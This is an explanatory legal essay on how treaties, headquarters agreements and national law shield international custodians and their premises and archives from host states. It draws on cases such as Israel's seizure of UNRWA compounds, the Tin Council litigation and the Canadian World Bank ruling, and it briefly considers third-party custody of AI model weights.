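# Privileges, immunities and host-state agreements as protection for international custodians

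## What international immunities are and how a host state grants them

International immunities are legal rules that stop a state's authorities from using their ordinary powers against an international organization, its property and its staff. Privileges, which usually come with them, are exemptions from burdens such as taxes, customs duties and immigration controls. States grant immunities and privileges by treaty and by national law. The most important grant comes from the host state, where the organization has its seat, an office or a storage facility.

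A custodian holds property or data for a state or institution, called the depositor. The state where the property or data is kept, called the host, can reach it in several ways. Police can search a vault. A court can order attachment, which freezes a debtor's property for a creditor even when a third party holds it. A regulator can demand records, and an intelligence service can copy them without telling anyone. A depositor must therefore either trust the host as well as the custodian or find a rule that binds the host.

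Gold, reactor fuel and refugees' personal data all raise this problem, and AI models may eventually do so too. Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A state might want a third party to hold model weights so that the state can keep using a model it depends on if the developer's government cuts off access, or so that no party to an agreement can run the model without the others.

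### Five terms

- Inviolability is a ban on entry, search or seizure by the host's authorities, usually joined to a duty to protect. Police who follow a burglar to the door of an inviolable building must get permission before they go in.
- Immunity from jurisdiction keeps a national court from hearing a claim against the organization. A judge must dismiss a landlord's suit for unpaid rent, however good the claim.
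- Immunity from execution protects property from measures that secure or enforce a claim. A supplier who has won a judgment still cannot seize the organization's bank account to collect on it.
- Functional immunity protects an official only for acts done in an official capacity. A prosecutor cannot charge an archivist for refusing, on her employer's orders, to open a file, but can charge her for drunk driving on a Sunday.
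- Waiver is an express decision by the holder of an immunity not to rely on it in a given case. The UN Secretary-General might waive a procurement officer's immunity so that a court can try him for taking bribes.

None of these removes the underlying obligation. The organization in the second example still owes the rent, but the landlord cannot collect it in the usual way.

### Why states grant immunity to organizations

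International immunities were modelled on those of embassies. *Immunities Accorded to Foreign Diplomats, Consular Officers, and Employees of International Organizations* (Congressional Research Service, 2008) explains that states have long protected one another's envoys on the basis of courtesy, reciprocity and agreement. Much of this protection depends on reciprocity. A government that lets its police search a foreign embassy can expect a search of its own embassy in return. US law also allows the President to give a country's diplomats more or less than the standard treatment, depending on how that country treats Americans.

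An organization cannot reciprocate the treatment it receives from a host state, because it has no territory or police and the host keeps no embassy on its soil. The Union of International Associations, a research body in Brussels, notes in the introduction to its *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988) that the practice of organizations grew largely out of diplomatic privileges, but that states had to modify reciprocity for representatives accredited to an organization rather than to the host. The UN still has some privileges drawn from diplomatic law. It may send sealed bags with the immunities of diplomatic bags, and its Secretary-General has the status of a diplomatic envoy.

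States justify an international organization's privileges and immunities by functional necessity rather than reciprocity, so the organization gets what its work requires. Article 105 of the UN Charter promises the UN "such privileges and immunities as are necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". There is also a political reason to protect an organization, especially from its host, which is the member best placed to interfere. According to the Congressional Research Service, members want the organization to be autonomous and don't want any single member to interfere unreasonably with it.

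Functional necessity limits immunities as well as justifying them. Section 34 of the treaty in the UIA edition, which covers UN-related agencies such as the World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund, requires its provisions to be interpreted in light of the functions that each agency's constitution gives it. A custodian that states founded to hold things has a strong case for immunity for what it holds, because protecting those things is nearly its whole function. A health agency that agreed to store a member's gold as a favour would have a much weaker case.

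### The General Convention

Protection comes from a multilateral treaty, an agreement with the host, and the host's own law. The leading multilateral treaty is the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted on 13 February 1946 and lawyers call the General Convention. According to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026), it had 162 parties on 30 April 2026, the same number as at the end of 2017.

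The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations has 36 sections, grouped into articles by subject. Article I gives the UN legal personality, so that it can contract, own property and sue. Article II protects its property, funds and archives. Article III covers communications, including the right to use codes. Articles IV to VII cover delegates of member states, officials, experts on missions, and the UN's own travel document. Article VIII covers the settlement of disputes, and the closing sections set out how states join and how long the treaty lasts.

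A custodian would look first at Article II. Section 2 gives the UN and its property immunity from "every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly waives it in a particular case, and no waiver extends to measures of execution. Section 3 makes the premises inviolable and protects property from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference by the executive, the courts or the legislature. Section 4 makes archives inviolable wherever they are. These sections contain no exceptions for commerce or national security. In effect, the drafters decided in advance what the UN's functions require, and on the text a host cannot reopen that question in individual cases, such as when a judge issues a warrant.

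Sections 2 and 3 protect the UN's own property "by whomsoever held", so they cover UN money in a commercial bank, but they do not plainly cover other people's property that the UN is looking after. Section 4 is wider because it covers documents "belonging to it or held by it". The agencies' treaty of 1947 partly closes this gap by defining property and assets to include property and funds that an agency administers in furtherance of its constitutional functions. A depositor should therefore check early whether a protected body owns a thing or only holds it.

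The General Convention gives officials narrower immunity. Most have only functional immunity, which section 18 limits to their words and acts in an official capacity. Under section 20, the Secretary-General has "the right and the duty" to waive an official's immunity where he judges that it would impede justice and that waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The host state cannot make that decision for him.

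Section 30 gives the UN a legal procedure to use instead of retaliation. If the UN and a member disagree about the treaty, the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which both must accept as decisive. Under section 35, a state that has joined the treaty stays bound by it for as long as it remains a UN member, unless a revised convention replaces the treaty.

These protections apply only to the UN, so a new custodian would need its own treaty. Its founders could base it on the two conventions of the 1940s, which the UIA describes as the usual models when a government invites a new intergovernmental body to set up its headquarters.

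### The headquarters agreement

A general treaty covers few of the practical questions of running a building in a particular city. An organization and its host state settle those in a treaty called a headquarters agreement. A useful example is the agreement that the United Nations (2017) signed with the Netherlands for a Humanitarian Data Centre in The Hague, because it concerns a place that handles data.

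Under the agreement, the Dutch authorities promise not to enter the centre without the consent of its head, although consent is presumed in a fire or similar emergency if nobody can reach the head or a deputy in time. They also promise police protection around the site. They must secure electricity and communications for the centre on fair terms, and during an interruption the centre has the same priority as essential organs of the Dutch state. The General Convention does not mention electricity, although a power cut may harm a store of digital material as much as a search would.

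The agreement also broadens and clarifies older wording. "Property" includes intellectual property and whatever the centre holds or administers, which deals with the ownership gap described above. Archives include documents "in whatever form". Dutch law applies on the premises except where it is inconsistent with the agreement, the General Convention or UN rules. If the two sides dispute whether a Dutch law conflicts with a UN rule, the UN rule applies until they settle the matter, so any delay disadvantages the host state.

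If three months of talks fail, either side can take a dispute to three arbitrators, whose award is final. The host cannot stall by declining to name an arbitrator, because the other side may then ask the President of the International Court of Justice to name one. The agreement gives neither party a right to cancel on notice. It ends if both parties consent, if the centre leaves the country, or when the centre's mandate is complete. Some provisions then continue while the centre winds up and disposes of its property.

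In return, the centre must cooperate with the Dutch authorities on security matters, taking the host's national security interests into account, and must not shelter people who are avoiding arrest. The security clause shows that the host kept some interest in what happens inside the centre, but it is unclear how broadly a government could interpret the clause.

### National law

Police officers and judges apply national law, and in many countries a treaty has no effect in court until the legislature enacts it. A government could therefore be bound internationally while its judges still issued orders against the organization. Section 34 of the General Convention addresses this problem by requiring that each state, when it joins, be able to give effect to the convention's terms under its own law.

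The simplest method is to copy the treaty's text into national law. The Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023) reproduce sections 1 to 27 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations in a schedule of provisions with the force of law. The schedule leaves out Article VIII, on disputes, where section 29 requires the UN to offer some other way of settling private claims. A Saint Lucian judge can thus dismiss a suit against the UN under the schedule, but will not find that matching duty in it.

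The United States took another route, starting with a domestic statute before the treaty existed. The *International Organizations Immunities Act* (1945) created a general framework that a president can apply to individual organizations by executive order. President Truman signed it on 29 December 1945 and designated the UN the following February, six days after the General Assembly adopted the General Convention. The UN–US Headquarters Agreement followed in 1947, but the United States did not ratify the General Convention until 1970, as the Congressional Research Service notes. For more than two decades, the UN's protection in its main host country therefore rested on the statute and the headquarters agreement, without the multilateral treaty.

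### The US Act of 1945

The Act requires that the United States participate in the organization under a treaty or an act of Congress, and that the President designate the organization by executive order. Under the U.S. Code's *Privileges and Immunities of International Organizations* (2016), a designated organization and its property have the same immunity from suit as foreign governments. Its property is also immune from confiscation and, unless the organization waives this protection, from search. Its archives are inviolable, and its officials have functional immunity. Unlike Article II of the General Convention, the Code has no separate rule that premises are inviolable, and it allows an organization to waive immunity in advance in a contract.

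The President may also withhold, limit or withdraw the privileges and immunities he grants under the Act. He may revoke a designation because of abuse "or for any other reason". The agencies' 1947 treaty is far stricter with states. Under section 24, a state that complains of abuse must first consult the agency and then go to the International Court of Justice, and it may withhold the privilege or immunity only if the court finds that abuse occurred.

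Presidents have used their power to limit these immunities. When Ronald Reagan designated INTERPOL, the international police organization, the White House (1983) order left out the clause on search, confiscation and archives. INTERPOL's files in the United States went without that clause's protection for 26 years, until Barack Obama removed the exception with a single sentence in the White House's *Executive Order 13524* (2009). A later president could restore the exception with an equally short order. The U.S. Code also lists eleven designations that were revoked outright. These appear to concern organizations that had closed or been replaced, as the African Union replaced the Organization of African Unity. Nothing in the list suggests that a president has used revocation as a punishment.

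The participation condition is a different kind of weakness. On 16 January 2026 President Trump designated the Board of Peace, a body his administration had promoted for work in Gaza and elsewhere, through the White House's *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (2026). The order asserts that the United States participates in the Board within the meaning of the Act but cites no treaty or statute authorizing that participation. Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump's Executive Order Granting Privileges and Immunities* (2026) argues that the condition is probably unmet, since the Senate never considered the Board's charter and no appropriation mentions it. The article concedes that a 2015 order for the International Renewable Energy Agency also cited no specific statute. It also warns that a doubtful designation invites lawsuits challenging it and that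 defending even a valid immunity takes time and money, which seems right whether or not the condition is met.

US participation in an organization can also end. *Trump Orders U.S. Withdrawal from International Organizations and Treaties* (McBrien, 2026) reports an order of 7 January directing departments to leave more than 60 bodies and treaties. According to notes in the U.S. Code, Congress changed the law in 1979 and 1998 so that the Act could still cover the International Labour Organization and the UN Industrial Development Organization after the United States withdrew from them. A custodian protected only by designation under the Act would depend on each president's goodwill and on continued US membership. The UN is better protected because the General Convention and the Headquarters Agreement would remain in force if its designation were revoked.

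### The depositor's own immunity

State immunity is a separate body of law. It rests on the principle that states are equal, so the courts of one should not judge another, and it does not require a headquarters agreement. Most states now apply restrictive immunity, which makes a large exception for commercial acts.

A custodian with states as depositors may be able to rely on both kinds of immunity. Suppose a state's creditor asks a court to attach gold that the state has deposited with an organization in another country. The organization can plead its own immunity from the court's order, and the depositor can plead that the gold is still state property, which state immunity protects from execution. The depositor's plea remains available even if the host has cut back the organization's immunity, as does the organization's plea if the depositor waived its immunity in a loan contract. The best-known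 custodian to which both kinds can apply is the Bank for International Settlements, which takes deposits from central banks under treaty protection of its own.

The US Act gives international organizations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. In 1945, American courts generally treated that immunity as close to absolute. Congress wrote the exception for states' commercial activities into law in 1976, which left the courts to decide whether it also applied to organizations.

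## Premises the host may not enter

The most direct way for a host to reach what a custodian holds is to send officials into the building. Section 3 of the General Convention forbids this for UN premises, but it leaves open who can let the police in, whose law applies inside and who must keep the electricity on. Headquarters agreements settle those questions. Two early examples are the agreement that the United Nations (1947) signed with the United States for its seat in New York and Austria's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (IAEA, 1959) contains the Austrian agreement.

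### Consent, law and refuge

In New York, American officials at every level of government need the Secretary-General's consent to enter on official business, and he can set conditions. In Vienna, the IAEA's Director General, or an officer he designates, holds that power. Both agreements also bar the service of legal process and the seizure of private property on the premises without the same consent. A custodian would value that rule because it also protects property the organization holds but does not own from bailiffs.

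Consent to enter must come from someone with authority to give it. *Protection and Effective Functioning of International Organizations* (Dikker Hupkes, 2009), a study of organizations in The Hague, gives the example of a desk clerk who agrees to let police in after an incident in the lobby. The clerk may lack that authority, and Dikker Hupkes advises hosts to keep contact details for the people who have it.

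Local law still applies inside inviolable premises. The IAEA's agreement recognizes the "extraterritoriality" of its seat, but under the same section Austrian law applies there unless the agreement or an IAEA regulation displaces it, and Austrian courts have jurisdiction over what happens in the building. The New York agreement has nearly the same rule. Dikker Hupkes compares inviolability to a blanket laid over the host's territory. Vandalism inside is still a crime under local law, though the police need permission to enter and make an arrest.

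Each organization can make regulations for its own premises. As at the humanitarian data centre in The Hague, these override inconsistent local law, even while a dispute about them is pending. Reasonable local fire rules still apply in both cities, as do sanitary rules in Vienna. Dikker Hupkes argues that an organization can override local law only if its host has expressly granted that power, because the ban on entry is usually enough protection. He also reports the legal scholar A. S. Muller's finding that most such regulations displaced local supervision and enforcement but did not change the substance of the law. Local supervision may be a greater danger to a custodian than the law's substance, since a safety inspector could see or copy what it holds, so a custodian should get written authority to override local law.

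Both organizations must keep their premises from becoming a refuge for people avoiding arrest, extradition or the service of legal process. This duty concerns people, so it does not require an organization to hand over an object or a file that a prosecutor wants. Section 3 of the General Convention contains no such duty. If the organization shelters a fugitive anyway, the host has grounds for complaint but, as Dikker Hupkes reads these clauses, still has no right to enter.

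### Electricity, water and communications

Both agreements promise the same fair terms and equal priority that the Netherlands later promised for the data centre, and they list water, gas, post and telephone as well as electricity. The host's authorities must use their powers to secure these services when the organization asks. Where Austrian authorities supply gas, electricity, water or heat, or control the price, the IAEA also pays no more than the lowest comparable rate for Austrian government offices. In New York, a city department or state agency may have to act, but the federal government accepts ultimate responsibility for all the authorities involved.

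Utilities bring outside workers into the building. The UN agreed to give passes to city and state workers who inspect and repair pipes and cables, and the IAEA must make similar arrangements on request. The host's duty to secure utility supplies extends only as far as its authorities' powers, so it might not be in breach if a private power company failed to supply electricity. A custodian of digital material would want its own generators whatever the treaty's terms.

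The IAEA's official communications are immune from censorship and interception, and it may use codes, couriers and sealed bags. Both organizations may also run their own radio facilities, which makes them less dependent on the host's network. The Vienna agreement allows the IAEA to operate laboratories and other technical facilities outside the headquarters area and provides a way to include them in the protected seat. The IAEA lists a separate agreement, approved by its Board of Governors in 1982, on its laboratories at Seibersdorf. A custodian could use the same method for a store some distance from its offices.

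### Staying out and keeping others out

Dikker Hupkes distinguishes the host's duty to abstain, which keeps its own officials out, from its duty to protect, which requires it to act against other people. The duty to abstain is close to absolute, while the duty to protect usually requires only that the host make an effort. In New York and Vienna the standard is "due diligence", so a host that posts a reasonable number of police has complied even if an intruder gets past them. Some Dutch agreements set a higher standard, requiring effective and adequate measures, while others contain no express duty to protect. Section 3 of the General Convention doesn't mention guards.

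Both hosts must police the boundary and, if the organization asks, send officers inside to keep order. They cannot station guards inside on their own initiative, however serious the threat, because the duty to abstain still applies.

A host can also fail to protect a site without sending officials into it. Mediafax's *ONU analizează decizia Israelului de a construi o bază militară*, which relays an Associated Press report, describes far-right protesters, including a member of parliament, overrunning the gate of a UN compound in East Jerusalem in front of police. If the police could have stopped them, their inaction had much the same effect as the host entering the compound itself.

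### Fires and other emergencies

If a fire breaks out at night and nobody answers the telephone, the ban on entry conflicts with the duty to protect. Many agreements, like the one for the data centre, therefore presume the organization's consent to entry. Dikker Hupkes finds three usual conditions: a fire or other emergency has occurred, it requires prompt protective action, and the authorities have failed to reach the organization's head or a deputy. Some agreements drop the third condition. The agreements for several courts and law-enforcement bodies in The Hague loosen the first by letting police act on reasonable cause to believe that an emergency is about to occur. Neither the New York nor the Vienna agreement has a clause of this kind.

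Lawyers disagree about when a host may enter without express consent if the agreement has no clause allowing it. Muller treats presumed consent as the general rule for practical purposes. Brandon, cited by Dikker Hupkes, reads an implied exception into the New York agreement for natural disasters and for cases where the authorities honestly believe that someone is about to commit a crime inside. Duffar, a French jurist, would imply a right of entry where an organization does dangerous work or lacks an adequate security service, though he acknowledges the controversy. The drafting history of diplomatic law weighs against these views. The states that drew up the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations debated an emergency exception for embassies and rejected it, while the 1963 convention on consulates includes one. Dikker Hupkes concludes that a host may presume consent only where a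 treaty allows it.

His view fits the texts better. The New York agreement bans entry without consent and names no exception, and states that wanted an exception have written one. Brandon's version would also be hard to limit, since police who need only an honest belief that a crime is coming could enter on a tip-off. But having no exception also puts a custodian at risk, because firefighters who obey the treaty may have to let the store burn. An express clause allowing entry only to save life and property, with the custodian's own fire crew responding first, would avoid most of both dangers.

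Some host agreements contain a much broader exception, a national security clause, which typically preserves the host's right to take whatever precautions its security requires. Swiss agreements with the International Labour Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization have one, as does Canada's with the International Civil Aviation Organization. Dikker Hupkes calls these clauses an anomaly that can seriously threaten the reliability of immunities, and writes that the Netherlands has signed none. Yet the 1990 Dutch agreement with the International Organization for Migration, which he quotes elsewhere in his study, reserves the government's right to take "all precautionary measures in the interests of its security". He does not read that article as an exception to inviolability, but a government under pressure might. A depositor would have to check the whole agreement for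 such a clause, because it may be a dozen articles away from the one on premises.

### Leased buildings

A building can be inviolable even if the organization using it doesn't own it. The Dutch agreement for Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, covers any building the agency uses for its functions by agreement with the government, "irrespective of ownership". The IAEA's agreement with Austria gives the IAEA permanent use and occupation of its seat, and requires Austria to ensure that nobody dispossesses the IAEA without its consent.

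A lease makes the boundary harder to draw. Most agreements define premises by use, so a shared lobby or staircase usually falls outside the protected area. A custodian that rented one floor of an office tower could have an inviolable vault reached by an unprotected corridor and served by power and data cables that run through the landlord's basement.

If premises are defined by their use, the host can also argue that a building loses its protection once the organization stops working there. Dikker Hupkes, following Muller, would presume that a building an organization officially occupies is in official use. That presumption helps the organization less if the building is empty because the host has banned the work done there.

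### East Jerusalem

This happened to UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, which had its headquarters in the Sheikh Jarrah district of East Jerusalem. Israel captured East Jerusalem from Jordan in 1967 and later annexed it, but most states consider it occupied. Israel has been a party to the General Convention since 1949. *Israel starts demolishing UN agency headquarters in East Jerusalem after ban* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in late 2024 Israel's parliament banned UNRWA's operations in Israel and official contact with the agency.

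Israeli authorities entered UNRWA's Sheikh Jarrah compound on 8 December 2025. Jerusalem officials said they were collecting unpaid property tax, although the General Convention exempts the UN from direct taxes. The Palestinian news agency WAFA reported in *UN Guterres strongly condemns Israeli raid on UNRWA headquarters* (2025) that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded that the compound remained UN premises and was inviolable. The same month, Israel's parliament banned water and electricity supplies to UNRWA properties and allowed the state to reclaim land from the agency's compounds in East Jerusalem.

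On 20 January 2026 police and land officials arrived with bulldozers and began to demolish the compound. Israel's foreign ministry argued that the compound had no immunity because the state owned the site and UNRWA had already stopped working there. It also called the agency "a greenhouse for terrorism". Israel accuses UNRWA of aiding Hamas, which UNRWA denies, and points to the involvement of some employees in the attack of 7 October 2023. In Sada El-Balad's *مفوض الأونروا*, UNRWA's head, Philippe Lazzarini, rejected the ownership claim, saying that the agency had leased the land from Jordan since 1952 and that the land had not been transferred to Israel. Guterres demanded that Israel stop the demolition, restore the compound and return it.

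In May 2026 the Israeli government approved a defence ministry complex on the site, with a museum and a recruitment office. Defence Minister Israel Katz described this as a decision about sovereignty, Zionism and security, according to Mediafax. Guterres called the decision "wholly unacceptable" and a breach of the inviolability of UN premises (UN Geneva, 2026).

By then Israel was also moving against UNRWA's training centre at Qalandia, north of the city, which had taught trades to young refugees since the 1950s. Abu Samra (2026) reports a raid on 30 June in *Israeli forces raid, shut down UNRWA-run training center north of Jerusalem*. Altawell (2026) reports another on 27 July, when soldiers held staff in a hall, in *Israeli army raids UNRWA training center north of East Jerusalem, detains staff*. According to Dincel (2026), in *UNRWA urges international community to protect training center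 after Israeli raid*, more than 50 security personnel entered on 25 August with at least four armoured vehicles while about 20 UNRWA staff were on site. This time they took over the centre, which UN News' *After Israeli seizure of Kalandia training centre, UNRWA warns of impact* (2026) notes was the last UNRWA facility still operating in East Jerusalem.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had personally ordered the evacuation under the law parliament had passed. Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danny Danon, argued that UNRWA had no property rights in the compound and that Israel had told the UN in advance to vacate it, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The UN again replied that its premises were inviolable. In *Statement by the United Nations Special Coordinator for the Middle East Peace*, Alakbarov (2026) said the International Court of Justice had reaffirmed in an October 2025 advisory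 opinion that the General Convention prohibits executive, administrative, judicial and legislative action against UN premises and property.

The UN has the stronger case on the text. Section 3 does not make inviolability depend on who owns the land, and it has no exception for staff misconduct. A host also does not obtain consent by giving notice. If the allegations are true, Israel could prosecute the people concerned or ask the UN to waive their immunity, but section 3 would still protect the building.

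The argument that UNRWA had left Sheikh Jarrah deserves more attention, because so many agreements define premises by their use. But Israel's own legislation had stopped the work there. If a host could end inviolability by banning an organization and then citing its empty rooms, the rule would protect only organizations the host was content to keep. The argument did not apply to Qalandia, where staff were inside.

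Guterres also complained in August of disrupted water and electricity at several UNRWA sites, according to News Central TV's *UN Chief Condemns Israeli Entry Into UNRWA Centre*. The utilities ban is harder to challenge under the General Convention, which has no utilities clause, so the UN must rely on the convention's general words against interference. UNRWA never had a headquarters agreement with Israel like those in New York and Vienna, only a 1967 exchange of letters that Israel ended in 2024.

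### Yemen and Nicaragua

The Houthi movement controls Sanaa, Yemen's capital, although few states recognize it as the country's government. In August 2024 it took over the UN human rights office there after making local staff hand over documents, vehicles and keys. A year later its forces entered offices of the World Food Programme and UNICEF and detained staff. The Houthis accuse UN employees of spying for the United States and Israel, which the UN denies. The loss of the documents shows how much the protection of archives depends on the protection of the building that holds them.

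Nicaragua seized the Managua office of the Organization of American States (OAS), the main regional body of the Americas, in April 2022. The OAS had declared that the 2021 election that kept President Daniel Ortega in power lacked legitimacy, and Nicaragua had given notice in November 2021 that it would leave. When it seized the office, the government also expelled the organization's representatives, accused the OAS of serving American intervention and announced that Nicaragua was no longer a member. But the OAS Charter makes withdrawal effective only two years after notice, so Nicaragua was still a member and still owed the organization its immunities.

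### Why some hosts stay out

No Austrian, Swiss or American government has seized the headquarters of an international organization in Vienna, Geneva or New York in this way, and the police have stayed outside even when relations were strained. In 1988, for example, the United States refused Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, a visa to address the General Assembly, which moved its debate to Geneva. A host can also plant listening devices without an open raid.

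Better drafting does not seem to explain very well why UN premises in New York and Vienna have been safer than UNRWA's. New York and Vienna have detailed agreements, while UNRWA had an exchange of letters, but section 3 of the General Convention binds Israel in the same words as it binds Austria and the United States. The United States also left the UN's headquarters alone for more than two decades before it joined the convention. Organizations in Geneva have weaker wording, because the security clauses give Switzerland an excuse for entry that section 3 never gave Israel, yet their buildings have been safer than UNRWA's.

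The host's interest explains more of its restraint. Austria, Switzerland and the United States gain income and diplomatic influence from the organizations they host, and seizing one organization's building would alarm the rest. Dikker Hupkes observes that a small group of countries hosts most organizations, so these states have a reputation to lose. In East Jerusalem, Sanaa and Managua, the authorities had turned against the organization before they took its building. Nicaragua is the most useful case because, unlike the other two, it wasn't complicated by war or a territorial dispute.

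Three seizures are a small sample, and states that want an organization also tend to sign detailed agreements with it, so the effect of an agreement's text is hard to separate from the effect of the host's interest in the organization. The text probably matters most in ordinary disputes, when the host does not want a confrontation and its officials only need to know whom to call. It also gives other governments a shared basis for objecting. Representatives of 49 diplomatic missions visited Qalandia the day before the August seizure, according to Dincel, but their visit did not prevent it.

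A host's interest can change, too. UNRWA worked in East Jerusalem under Israeli control for more than half a century before it lost its buildings there. The good record in Vienna, Geneva and New York also comes mostly from offices, whose contents the host had little reason to want. A custodian's store could be at greater risk, because the more valuable its contents are to the host, the more the host gains by entering.

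## Archives and data

A host state can try to obtain an organization's files without entering its building. A judge can order the organization to hand over documents, a litigant can produce a leaked copy in court, and investigators can go to the company that runs the organization's servers. Rules on archives are meant to prevent this, which is harder than protecting premises because information can be in several places at once.

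### Documents an organization owns or holds

Section 4 of the General Convention protects the UN's own documents even when they are in a lawyer's office or a rented warehouse. It also protects documents "held by" the UN that belong to others. If a ministry leaves its land register with a UN office during a war, the register is protected for as long as the UN holds it. A state that deposits records is therefore better protected than one that deposits gold, because the sections on UN property might not cover the gold.

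This wording leaves a gap. If the UN passes the register to a storage company, the register does not belong to the UN, and a creditor could argue that the UN no longer holds it either. A custodian should ask for wording that also covers what others hold on its behalf.

The drafters of the 1946 wording had paper in mind. Two agreements of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) update that wording in different ways. The bank's 1987 headquarters agreement with Switzerland, included in its *Basic Texts* (2019), protects documents and "data media" (objects that carry data, such as tapes and disks) if they belong to the bank or are in its possession. This clearly covers a backup tape in the bank's safe, but a rented server is a harder case because another company owns it and keeps it in its own building.

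The British agreement, BIS's *Host Country Agreement* for a technology centre in London, defines archives in full. They include computer programs and data in electronic form or any other medium, along with "all information therein contained". Because the definition covers the information itself, it matters less who owns the disk. The agreement gives BIS the right to use encryption and to move data in and out of the country without restriction. It also forbids interception of the centre's official communications, whereas the General Convention forbids only censorship.

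In other ways the British text is weaker. It protects only material related to the bank's activities, and it makes archives inviolable "at any time" without adding "wherever located". It also has a national security clause, Article 19, like those in some Swiss agreements. The clause lets the United Kingdom apply "all appropriate safeguards" but requires it to contact the bank immediately so that they can decide together how to protect the bank's interests.

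### The Tin Council's documents

The leading cases on archives concern evidence in court. The International Tin Council, an organization of states that bought tin to support its price, ran out of money in 1985, and years of litigation followed. In *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd*, private companies suing each other in London wanted to use documents that the Council claimed as part of its archives. British law made those archives as inviolable as an embassy's. The Council argued that outsiders had stolen documents, copied them illicitly, or bribed or deceived its staff to get them.

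Sydney Kentridge, a barrister on the other side, replied that inviolability restrains only the host state's officials, so even a thief could use a stolen document in court. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this argument in December 1987. Lord Bridge reasoned that inviolability exists to protect the privacy of communications, and that a court would condone the theft if it let the thief, or anyone who received the document from the thief, rely on it.

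The Council gained little from this victory because the House held that the people who supplied the documents had the Council's authority to do so. The UK Supreme Court later described the resulting rule in *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018). An outsider cannot use a document in court if he knew that the person who gave it to him had no authority to do so. If that person had authority, or reasonably appeared to have it, the copy is no longer the organization's document and loses its protection.

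A senior employee who usually deals with brokers might end a document's protection by giving it to one, even if her employer had privately told her not to, because she would appear to have authority to release it. A custodian can reduce this risk by telling depositors and business partners in writing who may release documents.

### The World Bank's investigation files

The Tin Council wanted to keep leaked copies of its documents out of court. The World Bank had voluntarily shared some information, and then faced a demand for related files that it had not released.

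The bank's investigators had heard allegations that employees of SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering firm, were conspiring to bribe Bangladeshi officials. The firm wanted a contract to supervise construction of the Padma bridge, which the bank was to help finance. The investigators gave some of their information to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which used it to get permission for wiretaps. After prosecutors charged four men, the accused challenged the wiretaps and asked a court in Ontario to order the bank to produce its files and its investigators to testify.

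The trial judge ordered the World Bank Group to produce the documents. Law Times' *Partial voluntary disclosure of documents did not amount to waiver of immunity* reports that he decided they were not archives and that inviolability protects only against search, seizure and confiscation. He also thought that the bank had waived its immunities by taking part in the police investigation. The Supreme Court of Canada set his order aside on 29 April 2016 in *World Bank Group v. Kevin Wallace, et al*.

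The bank's founding treaties say that its archives are inviolable but define neither term. According to the law firm Steptoe, the court took "archives" to mean the entire collection of stored documents and "inviolable" to cover an order to produce them. The accused could not argue that the bank didn't need immunity in this case, because the treaties don't make immunity conditional on need. Sharing some documents did not waive the protection of the others. On Steptoe's reading of the judgment, the bank could not waive the inviolability of its archives even expressly, though it could waive its employees' immunity. The court feared that implied waivers would expose the bank to questioning in the courts of every member state and discourage it from helping the police.

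BCCLA, a civil liberties group in British Columbia, had argued that an organization whose investigation leads to criminal charges should not be able to withhold its files from the defence, since they might help clear the accused. Steptoe agreed in part and would have preferred an immunity that depended on good faith, with a clear rule on waiver when investigators deliberately share information with a state. It also pointed out that the lead police officer had made no handwritten notes and had lost his electronic documents in a computer failure. The bank's files might therefore have helped show what he knew when he asked for the wiretaps.

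This is a serious objection, but a court can protect the accused without opening the archive. It can stop the prosecution or exclude evidence that the defence has had no fair chance to test. In 2017 an Ontario judge excluded the wiretap evidence in the Padma case and then acquitted the remaining defendants.

Under the Canadian ruling, the police could keep and use the copies the bank had given them, while the originals and the rest of the bank's archive stayed protected. A custodian could therefore report a theft to Canadian police and share some evidence without exposing the rest of its records. Courts in other countries do not have to follow the ruling, so a custodian could not be sure of the same result elsewhere.

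### The leaked embassy cable

The UK Supreme Court's 2018 case concerned an embassy, but it drew heavily on the Tin Council ruling, so it is a good guide to how British judges would treat an organization's files. Between 1971 and 1973 Britain removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean. In 2010 it declared a marine reserve around the islands and banned commercial fishing there. Olivier Bancoult, who chairs a group representing the islanders, claimed that the real purpose was to stop them from returning.

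His main evidence was a cable of May 2009 that WikiLeaks had passed to two British newspapers. In it, the US embassy in London apparently reported to Washington that a British official had said at a meeting that a marine park would, in effect, end the islanders' resettlement claims. The British government argued that no British court could receive the cable as evidence because it belonged to the embassy's inviolable archive.

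All seven judges held that the cable was admissible. They accepted the general rule that the host's courts may not use documents from an inviolable archive, or copies of them, without the owner's consent. They found that the rule did not apply here, first because the embassy had sent the cable to several American government offices and nobody had shown that the leaked copy came from the embassy rather than from one of them. The second reason was that the newspapers had published the cable, which Lord Sumption wrote had already destroyed the confidentiality the rule exists to protect. Bancoult still lost, because a majority thought the cable could not have changed the outcome.

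Under Lord Sumption's test, a document belongs to an embassy's archive if the embassy's staff control it, whoever wrote it and wherever it is. He expressly included electronic files if the staff control access to them, either directly or through the terms on which they sent the files to another part of their government. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2018), Lady Hale added that a confidentiality marking can be one of those terms. Lord Mance gave the marking less weight. The cable was classified as confidential, but he found no sign that the embassy had restricted what its recipients could do with it.

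A custodian that sends a depositor a copy of its records should attach written restrictions on their use, because otherwise the copy probably becomes part of the depositor's files and loses the protection of the custodian's archive. A leak to a handful of people would not end the protection, since Lord Sumption required the document to be freely available to anyone who cared to look. But a thief who publishes a file widely enough can end its protection in British courts, although Lord Sumption left open whether the thief himself could then rely on it.

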